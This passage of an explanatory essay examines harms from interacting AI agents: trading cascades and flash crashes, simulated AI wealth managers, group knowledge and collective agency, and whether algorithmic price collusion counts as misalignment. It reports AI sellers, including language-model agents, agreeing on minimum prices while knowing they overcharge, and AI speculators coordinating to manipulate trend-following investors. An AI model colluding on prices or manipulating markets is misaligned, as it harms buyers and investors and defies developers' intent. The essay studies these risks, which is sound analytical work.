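Here α is the share of the market that AI agents manage, and π is the fraction of that wealth under the rule. ε is the percentage of a client's wealth that an agent following the rule sells when prices fall by 1 per cent. λ/D is how far prices fall when someone sells 1 per cent of the market, and it depends on the buyers.

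One such rule keeps the value of a client's shares at a fixed multiple m of the amount the client can still afford to lose. If shares make up a fraction e of the client's wealth, the agent sells ε = (m − 1) × e per cent of that wealth for every 1 per cent fall in prices. The formula uses m − 1 rather than m because the fall itself provides part of the required reduction in the value of the shares. With m = 4 and e = 0.6, the agent sells 1.8 per cent of the client's wealth.

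Now suppose that half of the AI-managed wealth follows this rule, that AI agents manage 10 per cent of the market, and that selling 1 per cent of the market lowers prices by 5 per cent. The gain is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, and a fall of 1 per cent ends at 1.8 per cent. If AI agents managed 20 per cent of the market, the gain would be 0.9, and the same fall would end at 10 per cent. (All these inputs are invented.)

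An individual agent has the same rule, the same client and the same instructions in both markets. It knows m and e but not how many others follow the rule or how eager the buyers are, so it can't tell the two markets apart. On the four grades of knowledge, its knowledge of the size of the coming fall is absent. Past prices might give it some idea of the gain, but they would be least reliable in a crisis, when it most needed them, because buyers who are present in calm markets may leave.

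Someone with data from all the agents could do better. Kohli suggests estimating the gain from two slopes: how much the agents' combined trades move prices, and how much the agents trade after a price move. Estimating either slope requires the agents' total trades. Each investment platform has only its own clients' trades, but platforms could add up their totals in encrypted form and give a supervisor the sum without revealing anyone's account.

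### Knight Capital's faulty software

Trading software can also cause sudden, large losses without any cascade. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own system. The SEC described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before that morning, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the setting still started Power Peg. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and never retested Power Peg.

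The server therefore kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made Power Peg run on those too.

Knight's failure, like the flash crash, was automated, fast and unintended. But it did not depend on feedback between different firms' programs. Knight's server would have kept sending orders whatever other firms did, and correcting Knight's software alone would have prevented the loss. Other traders affected the size of the loss because they set the prices at which Knight bought and sold. Knight also had information about the problem before the market opened. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

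### AI agents that manage people's savings

The crash of 2010 involved professional traders. Kohli asks whether AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings could sell together in a similar way. The simulated market is based on the returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent built on one of a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI companies supply. The agent assesses each share, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and trades.

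The agents could act alike for two reasons. They may use the same model and therefore assess shares similarly, and they may also follow the same automatic rules, which reduce risk regardless of those assessments. In the main version, half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15 per cent from a previous peak. Agents check these rules every day and trade immediately.

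A single AI provider had about 80 per cent of chatbot use in September 2026. With that much reliance on one provider's models, the agents' opinions were about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they served. Spreading the clients equally among ten providers made no measurable difference to market-wide selling, because similar opinions mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another. This crowded them into the same companies but took little money out of the market as a whole.

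Shared automation mattered much more. Kohli measured the fall that the agents themselves caused over five days, in the worst 1 per cent of cases. It was 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent of the market, and giving them more varied settings for their risk rules cut it by about half. The fall was also smaller when agents with the same opinions checked each client only once every 21 days, on different days. Agents that checked daily caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, though these estimates are rough.

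A shared model is dangerous when its errors affect everyone. In another test, Kohli gave all of one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. Prices fell by about 1 per cent when the provider served 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.2 per cent when it served 10 per cent.

Each agent in the model tracks its own client's losses and the volatility of the market. But the volatility it measures includes price moves caused by other agents. It cannot distinguish these moves from those caused by ordinary news about companies, so it may react to the other agents' selling as if it were an outside danger. A supervisor watching volatility over a longer period would not notice much either, because over ten simulated years it was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents managed 15 per cent of the market.

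However, the simulated agents did not produce a runaway cascade. Each extra sale moved the price less than the one before, which kept the loop gain low. Even in a harsher version where the price impact did not shrink, every agent followed risk rules and agents managed 20 per cent of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to turn a 1 per cent fall into one of 1.06 per cent. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from many agents responding to the same signal at once, rather than to each other. The gain of 0.8 illustrates how cascades work and is not an estimate of what these agents would do.

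When Kohli replayed historical crashes with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 crash slightly shallower because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

These figures depend on a simplified market. The agents are sets of rules, not language models, and the simulation contains no other investors who foresee the selling and trade on it. Such investors might buy when prices fell too far, or sell first and make the fall worse. Kohli also had no data on real AI-managed trading to compare with the model, because such trading doesn't yet exist on a large scale.

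### Traders that learn and traders that plan

Unlike agents with fixed rules, agents that learn may behave differently depending on what they have experienced. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market. Traders that had never been through a price bubble learned to follow short-term trends, which made bubbles larger. Those trained on bubbles behaved more like investors who compare a share's price with its value, and tended to dampen bubbles and sometimes prevented them. The researchers suggest that bubbles could therefore become likely again each time the memory of the last one fades.

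An agent can make a bubble larger without any concept of a bubble, since it only has to learn that buying after a rise has paid off. But some traders profit because they expect others to follow a trend. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes an older economic model in which speculators receive good news about a share and know that some investors buy whatever has recently gone up. The speculators therefore buy more than the news justifies, which pushes the price too high, and the trend-followers then buy as well. In the standard version, the speculators sell to them at a profit.

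*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents, which can also come to amplify trend-followers. It adds a threshold at which market makers withdraw. They return only once conditions are better than when they left, an effect called hysteresis, so a market could stay fragile after the original pressure has eased.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow trends. Unlike the fund's sell program in 2010, such agents plan around other investors' reactions, so they need some estimate of how strongly those investors will buy after a rise, which is part of the loop gain. The trend-followers may not know what is happening,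 but the speculators would have information about the overpricing and act on it. The speculators might still not know when the price will fall back or how much damage the fall will do elsewhere.

### Warnings and actual use

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In a 2024 speech, he had raised similar concerns about "deep trading agents", partly autonomous systems that the people working with them might not fully understand, and said that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reported.

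In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts (*Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, The Business Times, 2026). Kohli's results suggest that the most important factor is whether the agents all sell at once, and agents with different opinions can still do that if their risk rules are alike.

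These are warnings about what may happen. Hall himself told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. In its April 2026 *response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank still did not think that firms were using AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders at large investment firms say they expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people still matter in trading.

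Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but it fits the Bank's assessment. Advice from AI is already much more common than trading by AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them ask similar models the same question when the market falls, they could all sell at the same time, even though each person places the order by hand.

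## Whether a group of agents can know what no member knows

No program that traded in the 2010 crash had information about the crash as a whole, but the programs may have had it as a group. People say that a bank knew about a fraud, or that a government knew about an epidemic, without having any one official in mind. If a group of AI agents can know things in this way, it could knowingly cause a harm that no member knows about. The whole group could then count as the AI system under DeepMind's scheme, and the harm could count as misalignment.

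### A committee that reports what its members reject

Philosophers disagree about whether a group's knowledge is anything more than its members' knowledge. *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (Kallestrup, 2025) distinguishes deflationists, who think a group knows a fact if and only if at least most of its members know it, from inflationists, who think a group can know a fact that its members don't. If the deflationists are right, a group of agents can't know about a harm that none of the agents knows about.

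The simple deflationist view is harder to defend when groups vote. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List (2005) imagines three experts reporting on air pollution in a city. They must judge whether the average particle level exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre (p), whether residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease if it does (p → q), and whether residents have that higher risk (q).

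| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority's three judgements cannot all be correct, a problem called the discursive dilemma. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, gives every member equal weight, and decides each proposition only from the members' views on that proposition, using the same rule for all propositions.

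The committee could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on p and p → q and deriving q from the results. It would then report a higher risk, although two of the three experts deny it. With three premises, it can report something that nobody believes. Suppose q is true if and only if three premises are all true, and each expert rejects a different one. Every premise gets two votes out of three, so the committee accepts q while all three experts reject it. If q is true, the committee has reached a correct conclusion that none of its members believed.

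List also describes a procedure in which specialists each judge only their own premise, so the group can reach a conclusion that no member has considered. This works only if the group has a formal or informal structure for endorsing a judgement as its own. A court or an expert panel has such a structure, but the people who happen to be in London's Leicester Square at a given moment do not. Two rival pricing programs are more like that crowd, because they have no procedure for combining their tables of values into a joint judgement.

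### Knowledge through a division of labour

Groups can also combine information without voting. Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, retells Edwin Hutchins's description of navigation on the USS Palau before satellite positioning. As the ship approached port, a team of eight worked out its position every three minutes. One member chose landmarks from the map, and others on deck measured the direction to each. Another drew these lines on the map and checked the resulting position against the depth of the water. The measurements had to be almost simultaneous, so nobody could have worked out the position alone, but at the end of each round the head of navigation knew it.

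The philosopher Alexander Bird makes a bolder claim about science. In his example, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone else forgets it. Bird thinks the scientific community still knows the result because the article remains accessible. Faulkner quotes him as writing that for the system to know something, "what is in people's heads is not important". Bird's *When is There a Group that Knows?* draws on research into distributed cognition, the study of thinking spread over several people and their tools.

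Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* sets out the conditions for this kind of knowledge. The information must be true and accessible to the relevant members. The group must produce statements, have ways to filter out false ones (such as peer review), and use the results in its actions or further inquiry.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a group acts only through its members. Knowing something normally makes it rational to act on it, but if no scientist remembers Dr N.'s result, it would be irrational for the community to approve a drug that depends on that result. And if most scientists came to believe the opposite and approved drugs on that basis, the community's belief would seem to cancel whatever it had known. In her view, the community is only in a position to know the result, like someone with an unread encyclopedia.

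Povich replies that knowledge has to help cause an action, and that acting in line with a fact is not enough. Suppose one automated system finds Dr N.'s article and checks its statistics, and a second uses the result to recommend a drug, which an official approves with a click. The forgotten result has then guided the community, although no scientist is aware of it. Povich also thinks that a reliable and accessible publication could count against the contrary belief, rather than the belief counting against the publication.

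Some positions fall in between. Faulkner accepts that Dr N.'s result is collective knowledge but sees no need for a collective that knows it, since a later reader can learn it directly from the article. *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* defends group knowledge that doesn't reduce to members' knowledge but still depends on features of individuals.

Lackey's objection about action seems right for information that nobody uses. Two trained pricing tables together imply that prices will return to a high level after a disturbance, but nobody can act on this distributed knowledge until someone pools the tables. To avoid this objection, a group-level representation would have to already affect what the group does, as the position on the ship's chart affects the helmsman's steering.

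Povich's example shows how that could happen without any person being aware of it. In a group of AI agents, however, the system that found the article would be a member, and it would represent the result. So would a program that counts the experts' votes and derives q. Any component that combines the pieces and passes on the answer has the answer, so a member may know it. Bird's and Povich's cases therefore support the idea that a group can know more than its human members, but they much less clearly support the idea that it can know more than any of its parts.

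### Treating the group as one agent

Another approach starts from what the group does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Companies can qualify, because economists explain their behaviour best by treating each one as a single agent with beliefs and goals. List borrows this test from Daniel Dennett, who counts anything as an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. Workers on strike do not usually qualify, even though they act together, because their individual goals can explain the strike.

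According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), some critics of this reasoning accept that a collective can have the combined agency of its members but deny that it has any agency of its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated companies, whose beliefs and goals may differ from those of their members.

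Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the behavioural approach into a mathematical test. A researcher builds a detailed model with every member in it and a simpler model with a single agent in place of the group. A translation connects the two. The researcher then makes interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the system, and lets the rest respond. The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention y in the chosen set,

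translated response of the group to y = response of the single agent to the translated y

The group is a collective agent if the single agent in a valid model responds rationally to some goal. This usually means choosing whatever serves the goal best, given everything else. Any behaviour is compatible with an agent that doesn't care about anything, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it changes its strategy in some circumstances.

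### An actor and a critic

Their first example is a common design in reinforcement learning. A component called the critic has the goal of accurately predicting the reward for each action. Another, the actor, chooses the action, and its goal is a high score from the critic. Neither has the reward itself as its goal.

Suppose there are two possible actions and two possible states of the world. Action a leads to state 1 with probability s_a, and state k brings a reward with probability r_k. An accurate critic gives action a the score

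Q(a) = r_0 × (1 − s_a) + r_1 × s_a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 does so with probability 0.8, and that the chance of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic scores action 0 at 0.41 and action 1 at 0.76, so the actor picks action 1. If a researcher swaps the two rewards, the critic's scores become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would choose the same action as the actor in each case, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of r and s.

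The proof explains why the whole system has a reason to influence the state of the world, even though an earlier method for detecting incentives implied that neither of its components does. Only the whole system has the goal of getting rewards, but the information it uses is in one component, the critic, which represents the expected reward of each action. A group can therefore have a goal that none of its members has without knowing anything its members don't.

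### When there is no collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents, because their combined rule never changes. This holds when every member follows a fixed rule whatever changes elsewhere, the translation preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends, and every change in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the real group.

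A fixed rule can produce varying actions. On Amazon, profnath's price changed every day, but its program would have kept the same multiplier whatever multiplier its rival used. The result therefore suggests that the two booksellers' programs were not a collective agent. It also suggests that a pair of Q-learning tables is not a collective agent once training has stopped, and that even a single such table is not an agent. To find agency in these systems, one has to include the learning process or the people who would rewrite the program if circumstances changed.

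Members that adapt can still fail the test, even if they share a goal. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both choose option B, 1 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If each agent just makes the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck on A because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick B. The pair would pass if each agent expected the other to adapt to its choice, so whether a group passes depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

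### Countries as voters and as agents

Whether a group resembles a single agent can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new result of the votes. They then tried to predict it with a model in which each country is one agent with a benefit of the same form. A neural network learned the translation from 1,000 such changes and faced 500 new ones. For comparison, the last column shows how much smaller the error was than if one had ignored the changes altogether.

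| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error if one ignores the changes | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the first procedure, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. The one-agent model is exactly right here because the sum of the citizens' benefits has the same form as one agent's benefit, so the remaining error comes from estimating the model. Median voting is more informative because there was no guarantee in advance that a country using it would behave like one agent.

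Under the third procedure, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The result is poor partly because a model that makes one prediction per change cannot anticipate who will be chosen. Each of these citizens is perfectly rational, but a country has no stable preferences when a different one decides each time.

### Changing one seller's costs

The same kind of test could show whether two pricing algorithms act as a joint monopolist. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, suppose seller 1's cost rises from 1 to 1.2 while seller 2's stays at 1. A joint monopolist would charge the same margin over cost on both products:

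margin = μ / (1 − q_1 − q_2)

Two competitors would each count only their own sales in this formula. Solving the equations gives these prices:

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, before | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| Competition, after | 1.609 | 1.532 |
| Joint monopoly, before | 1.925 | 1.925 |
| Joint monopoly, after | 2.067 | 1.867 |

Seller 1's price rises by about 0.14 under both competition and joint monopoly, so it does little to distinguish them. Seller 2's price is more informative, because a competitor would raise it by 0.06 as its rival has become more expensive, while a joint monopolist would lower it by 0.06 to move buyers to the product that is now cheaper to supply.

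A researcher would have to let the algorithms learn again after the change, because frozen tables cannot pass the test. The original set of prices is also unsuitable, because its steps of almost 0.04 are too coarse and it includes nothing above 1.97.

The algorithms might not respond like a monopolist, because each one is rewarded only for its own profit and seller 2 has no way to compensate seller 1. If they did respond that way, seller 1's profit per round would fall from 0.338 to 0.191, while seller 2's would rise from 0.338 to 0.426. The pair might still pass the test if researchers assumed a different goal, such as one that gives seller 1's profit more weight. But a good fit means much less if researchers can choose the goal after seeing the prices.

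The evidence also suggests that joint profit is not the goal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller up to the monopoly price. A joint monopolist would have raised the other seller's price to match, but that seller nearly always cut its price. Cooperation also rarely survived a change of partner. However, these experiments forced prices or partners on agents that had stopped learning, so they don't show how a pair that was still learning would adapt to a change in cost.

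The mathematics assumes that the agents have reached an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not naturally describe agents that are still learning, whose strategies may cycle. Few of the trained pricing agents were making the best response to their partner, so a fair test would have to allow for agents that are only roughly rational.

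### No goal behind a crash

A market crash is a much poorer candidate, because it is hard to name a goal that it serves. The mutual fund in 2010 wanted to protect its shares, and the collapsing price meant it sold its futures for less. If the traders together had formed an agent that aimed at low prices, it would presumably have kept selling after the exchange's five-second pause, but the price steadied and then rose. The recovery fits separate reactions better than a common aim, although the pause was not a controlled experiment, since it also gave buyers time to return.

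The fund's program also kept the same selling rule throughout, as the result about fixed rules requires, but some other firms did not, because their staff stepped in and held back from trading. The result therefore cannot rule out collective agency for the market as a whole, though nothing about the crash suggests it.

### Goals without knowledge

Even if a pair of pricing agents passed the test with joint profit as its goal, the pair might not know that it was harming buyers. Jørgensen and colleagues judge a group only by its behaviour, and they do not claim that this captures everything philosophers mean by agency. One can predict a joint monopolist's prices from its costs, the demand formula and the goal of profit, without considering what buyers lose.

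List's definition is stricter, since it requires an agent to represent how things are. But under Dennett's test, the pair would have only the beliefs that help to predict its prices, and beliefs about costs and demand would be enough for that. Evidence that the pair knew about the harm would have to show that its behaviour depended on the harm. For instance, one could vary how much buyers lose while keeping sales and profits the same, and see whether the prices changed.

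### Whose intent a group could defy

DeepMind's definition of misalignment also requires the system to cause harm against its developer's intent. When one company builds and runs a team of agents, the team has a developer, and it makes sense to ask whether the team did what that developer wanted. Two rival sellers' programs may have different developers, each of whom wants a profit for its own client, so the pair has no joint plan to depart from. If both developers wanted their programs to compete, saying that the pair went against their wishes only compares each program with its own developer's intent, which doesn't require a group agent.

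One could hold the group itself responsible instead of the developers. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that organised groups that qualify as moral agents can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. This could cover harms that the members' individual responsibility does not fully account for. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note that the law often makes a company liable instead of its individual employees, and suggest creating comparable legal and technical structures for collectives of AI agents.

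A company, though, has property, a registered name and a procedure for making decisions. AI agents can organise themselves to a considerable extent without any of these. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through a message board and developed shared conventions and offices, but had no unified way of making decisions and no institution through which anyone could hold the collective responsible. It also warns that observers tend to blame the most visible leader, who may not be the main cause of what the group did.

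The markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would supply some of what is missing. Every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and must deposit money before it takes on high-stakes tasks. It loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. List's 2021 paper proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or someone has agreed to take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that such an agreement can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there is an independent case for holding the group responsible.

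That argument is reasonable for an automated company whose agents divide up its work, but much weaker for competing sellers, because competition law expects them to make decisions separately. Treating the sellers' programs as one firm would give victims someone to sue, but it would assume a joint enterprise that the evidence has not yet established.

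## Applying the definitions to price collusion and flash crashes

If a group of independent sellers or traders is not itself an agent, only its members can know about the harm they cause together. This suggests that such a harm can be neither misalignment nor a mistake under DeepMind's scheme. Shah and colleagues do not discuss price collusion or flash crashes when they define their risk areas, so this argument and the verdicts on each case are reconstructed from their definitions.

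1. A harm is misalignment only if an AI system knew about it.
2. No agent knew about the harm.
3. A harm is a mistake only if a short sequence of outputs from one AI system directly caused it.
4. Each agent's outputs would have been harmless on their own.
5. Therefore the harm is neither misalignment nor a mistake.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 holds under the short definition of misalignment but not under the precise one, which requires only an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. A sycophantic model can have such a reason without any information about harm. Replacing "knew about it" with "had such a reason for its outputs" would repair the premise, but premise 2 would need the same change and would then be much harder to defend. An agent with no information about buyers' losses may still contain, or have had in its training, something that led to high prices. The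 argument is tempting partly because it treats having information about harm and having such a reason as the same thing.

In the narrow sense, premise 2 is plausible for Q-learning sellers, whose tables hold nothing about buyers, and for the programs that traded in 2010. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) models several traders, each trying to carry out its own orders well. They may not know a small crash is coming, even just before it starts. Each may misjudge how its own trades move the price and what the price would have done without them. Premise 2 is much less plausible for language models. The agents that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's game knew they were charging more than they would under competition, and many others could probably say that buyers lose.

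Premise 3 follows the summary of the DeepMind paper, where a mistake must "directly" cause harm. The later chapter omits "directly" and requires only that the outputs lead to harmful consequences. Both versions refer to a single AI system.

As it stands, premise 4 is false for prices. Suppose one of two sellers charges 1.775, the typical price of a pair of Q-learning agents, while the other charges the competitive price of 1.473. By the demand formula for that market, buyers lose 0.10 per round compared with competition. If both sellers charge 1.775, buyers lose 0.27. Two separate high prices would account for 0.20 of that loss, and the remaining 0.07 comes from the combination. But a seller would not benefit from raising its price alone, because its profit would fall from 0.223 to 0.163, so it would have good reason to lower its price again. The premise should therefore be that no seller's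 outputs would have kept prices high without the other's.

Even this can be doubtful when one of the sellers is a simple program. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language-model sellers that faced simple undercutting rules quickly found a way to avoid prices near cost. They set a high price and the rules responded to it, so one seller mostly controls prices in such a market.

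The conclusion also does not follow from premise 4 alone. The grid agent's orders would have been harmless if the transmission line had been sound, and the joke about death would have been harmless anywhere but at a funeral. Shah and colleagues count both as mistakes, so an output can be a mistake even if it would have done no harm in other circumstances. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat a rival's price differently from a worn-out line. The best reason is probably that the line does not respond to the grid agent's strategy, whereas each seller's program responds to the other's, so it is arbitrary to single out either program as the direct cause. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "direct", which Shah and colleagues do not define.

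With these repairs, the argument works for the 2010 crash as a whole, though the crash also included smaller harms that look like ordinary mistakes, such as a stop-loss order that sold its owner's shares for a cent each. The argument also works for Q-learning sellers if "knowing" is used in its narrow sense. It fails for sellers that openly agree on prices.

A harm that is neither misalignment nor a mistake may still be a structural risk. The table covers the conditions for all three areas. It treats the 2010 programs as AI systems, which is generous, since most of them probably followed fixed rules.

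| Condition | Q-learning sellers | Language-model sellers | The 2010 crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: the system knew about the harm | No | Many could probably report it | No |
| Misalignment: an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse | Disputed | Possibly, such as a wish to avoid price wars | Doubtful, as people chose the rules |
| Misalignment: harm against the developer's intent | Often not | Depends on who the developer is | Yes |
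| Mistake: few outputs, in roughly constant surroundings | No, if training counts | Sometimes | No, as buyers disappeared within minutes |
| Mistake: one system directly caused the harm | Only in part | Only in part | No |
| Structural: several parties interacted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structural: no single change would have prevented it | No for two sellers, less clear for many | Depends on the models and their number | Disputed |
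| Structural: nobody intended the harm | Yes, unless designers coordinated | Doubtful if the sellers agreed openly | Probably |
| Structural: plenty of time to counteract the cause | Usually | Depends on how often prices change | Not once the selling had begun |

Many of the entries depend on how one reads the condition, and four of the conditions cause most of the trouble.

### Whether a rival belongs to the training process

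DeepMind's notion of knowledge includes the training process. If two sellers' agents learned together, each agent was present throughout the other's training, so the high price may have an intrinsic reason after all.

The argument for this view is that a pricing agent's reward depends only on the seller's profit, so training favours whatever raises profit, whether or not it hurts buyers. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as a flawed reward, and flawed cognition that arises in other ways. The pricing agent resembles their stock-market trader, whose rewards favoured fraud that nobody caught. Anyone with the complete training records of two sellers could also work out why their prices ended up high.

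Another possible reason is that the agents stop experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning with limited experimentation for any number of sellers. It gives conditions under which high prices persist and a minimum probability that they arise. Once experimentation ends, prices stay fixed, and the agents never learn what they would gain by undercutting their rivals. A developer chooses how much its own agent experiments, so limited experimentation looks like a fact about that agent's training process.

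On the other side, a rival is part of the environment, which is where extrinsic reasons lie. A developer controls its own agent's reward, but not how another firm's agent learns. If everything an agent met in training counted as intrinsic, an agent that learned by running a real power grid could hardly have an extrinsic reason for damaging it, and the distinction would disappear for any agent that learns while doing its job. Shah and colleagues also trace misalignment to two sources: a flawed reward or other specification, and an unintended goal that fits the training but leads to bad results in new situations. They describe both as properties of the AI system, not of its setting or its interactions with the world.

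Pairing agents that trained separately helps to decide between these views, because if the reason for collusion is inside an agent, it should remain when the agent gets a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents in the same kind of market, with 20 possible prices. The pairs gained 70 to 87 per cent of the possible extra profit, depending on the sellers' costs. The researchers then turned learning off and matched agents from different pairs. The new pairs earned only competitive profits on average, and more rounds of play did not raise their profits. When the new partner had different costs from the old one, the extra profit fell by 72 per cent on average.

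The agents had the same rewards and the same kind of training as before, so neither can fully explain the high prices. They also depended on two particular agents having learned together.

In a second experiment, each agent could see its own last price but not its rival's. High prices then appeared mainly in the markets with higher costs, but they stayed almost the same when an agent was paired with a new rival. The reason for the high price does seem to be inside an agent of this kind, and its developer could look for it there without examining the rival. Surprisingly, then, the case for calling an agent misaligned is stronger for these agents than for those with more information about the market.

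The case against an intrinsic reason seems stronger for agents that see both prices. The reward and the end of experimentation help to explain the high price, but the same agents compete when their partner changes. A full explanation must also include their joint training, which no single developer designed.

Whether a rival agent is part of a firm's training process depends on how the firm trains its own agent. Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents needed more than a million rounds to settle, and over two million on average, so a firm would probably train its agent in a simulation first. The firm would have to supply the simulated rival itself, which makes that rival clearly part of its training process. But what the agent learned from the simulated rival would probably be of little use against a real one. High prices would be more likely to return if the agents kept learning in the market,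 where the rival belongs to another firm.

The high price also fits part of Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that these agents overlook chances to earn more. Buyers pay more because neither agent finds the price cuts that would raise its own profit. The high price does not fit the rest of the definition, which involves a short sequence of outputs, because the agents reached their prices over two million rounds.

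### Developers who want high profits

A seller that knows it is overcharging may still be doing what its developer wants. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, buyers in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were about as badly off as they would be under a monopoly. The sellers' profits were also close to a monopolist's, so a developer who cared only about profit would have had little reason to object.

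The four GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that they earned less than competing firms would. Any developer would object to this result, and it is the harm in these experiments that most clearly goes against the developer's intent. Yet nothing in the agents' plans suggests that they realised the effect of their prices.

It is also unclear who the developer of a language-model seller is, because one company trained the model and another wrote its pricing instructions. If the agents agree on minimum prices without being told to, they presumably go against the intent of the company that trained the model, but perhaps not of the firm that uses it, which may be happy with the result. If the firm did tell them to, this would be misuse under the DeepMind scheme, because a user would be deliberately causing harm that the model's developer does not want.

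A harm that the developer wants is harder to classify. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer does not intend, and the later definition of structural risk excludes harm that any human intends. Only the earlier definition could include a harm the developer wants, and only if no single change would have prevented it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues stress that nobody designed or instructed their algorithms to collude. But designers might realistically know all about a collusive scheme while their agents know nothing about the harm. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that rival firms could coordinate on general features of their algorithms, such as which prices an agent can see, and then train them separately. The resulting high prices could survive when the agents met in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice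 of an algorithm as a strategic decision, and studies both how a designer would best respond to a rival's choice and how designers might collude.

A developer writing about its own safety measures can reasonably leave out developers who want to do harm, but a regulator could not. Buyers pay the high prices, but their interests count under the definition of misalignment only if the developer cares about them. Two sellers could therefore behave identically, and only the one with the more scrupulous developer would be misaligned.

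### What a single change would prevent

The earlier definition of structural risk excludes harms that a single change, such as aligning one system better, would have prevented. Collusion between two Q-learning sellers seems to fall outside this definition, because most of the coordination disappeared when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

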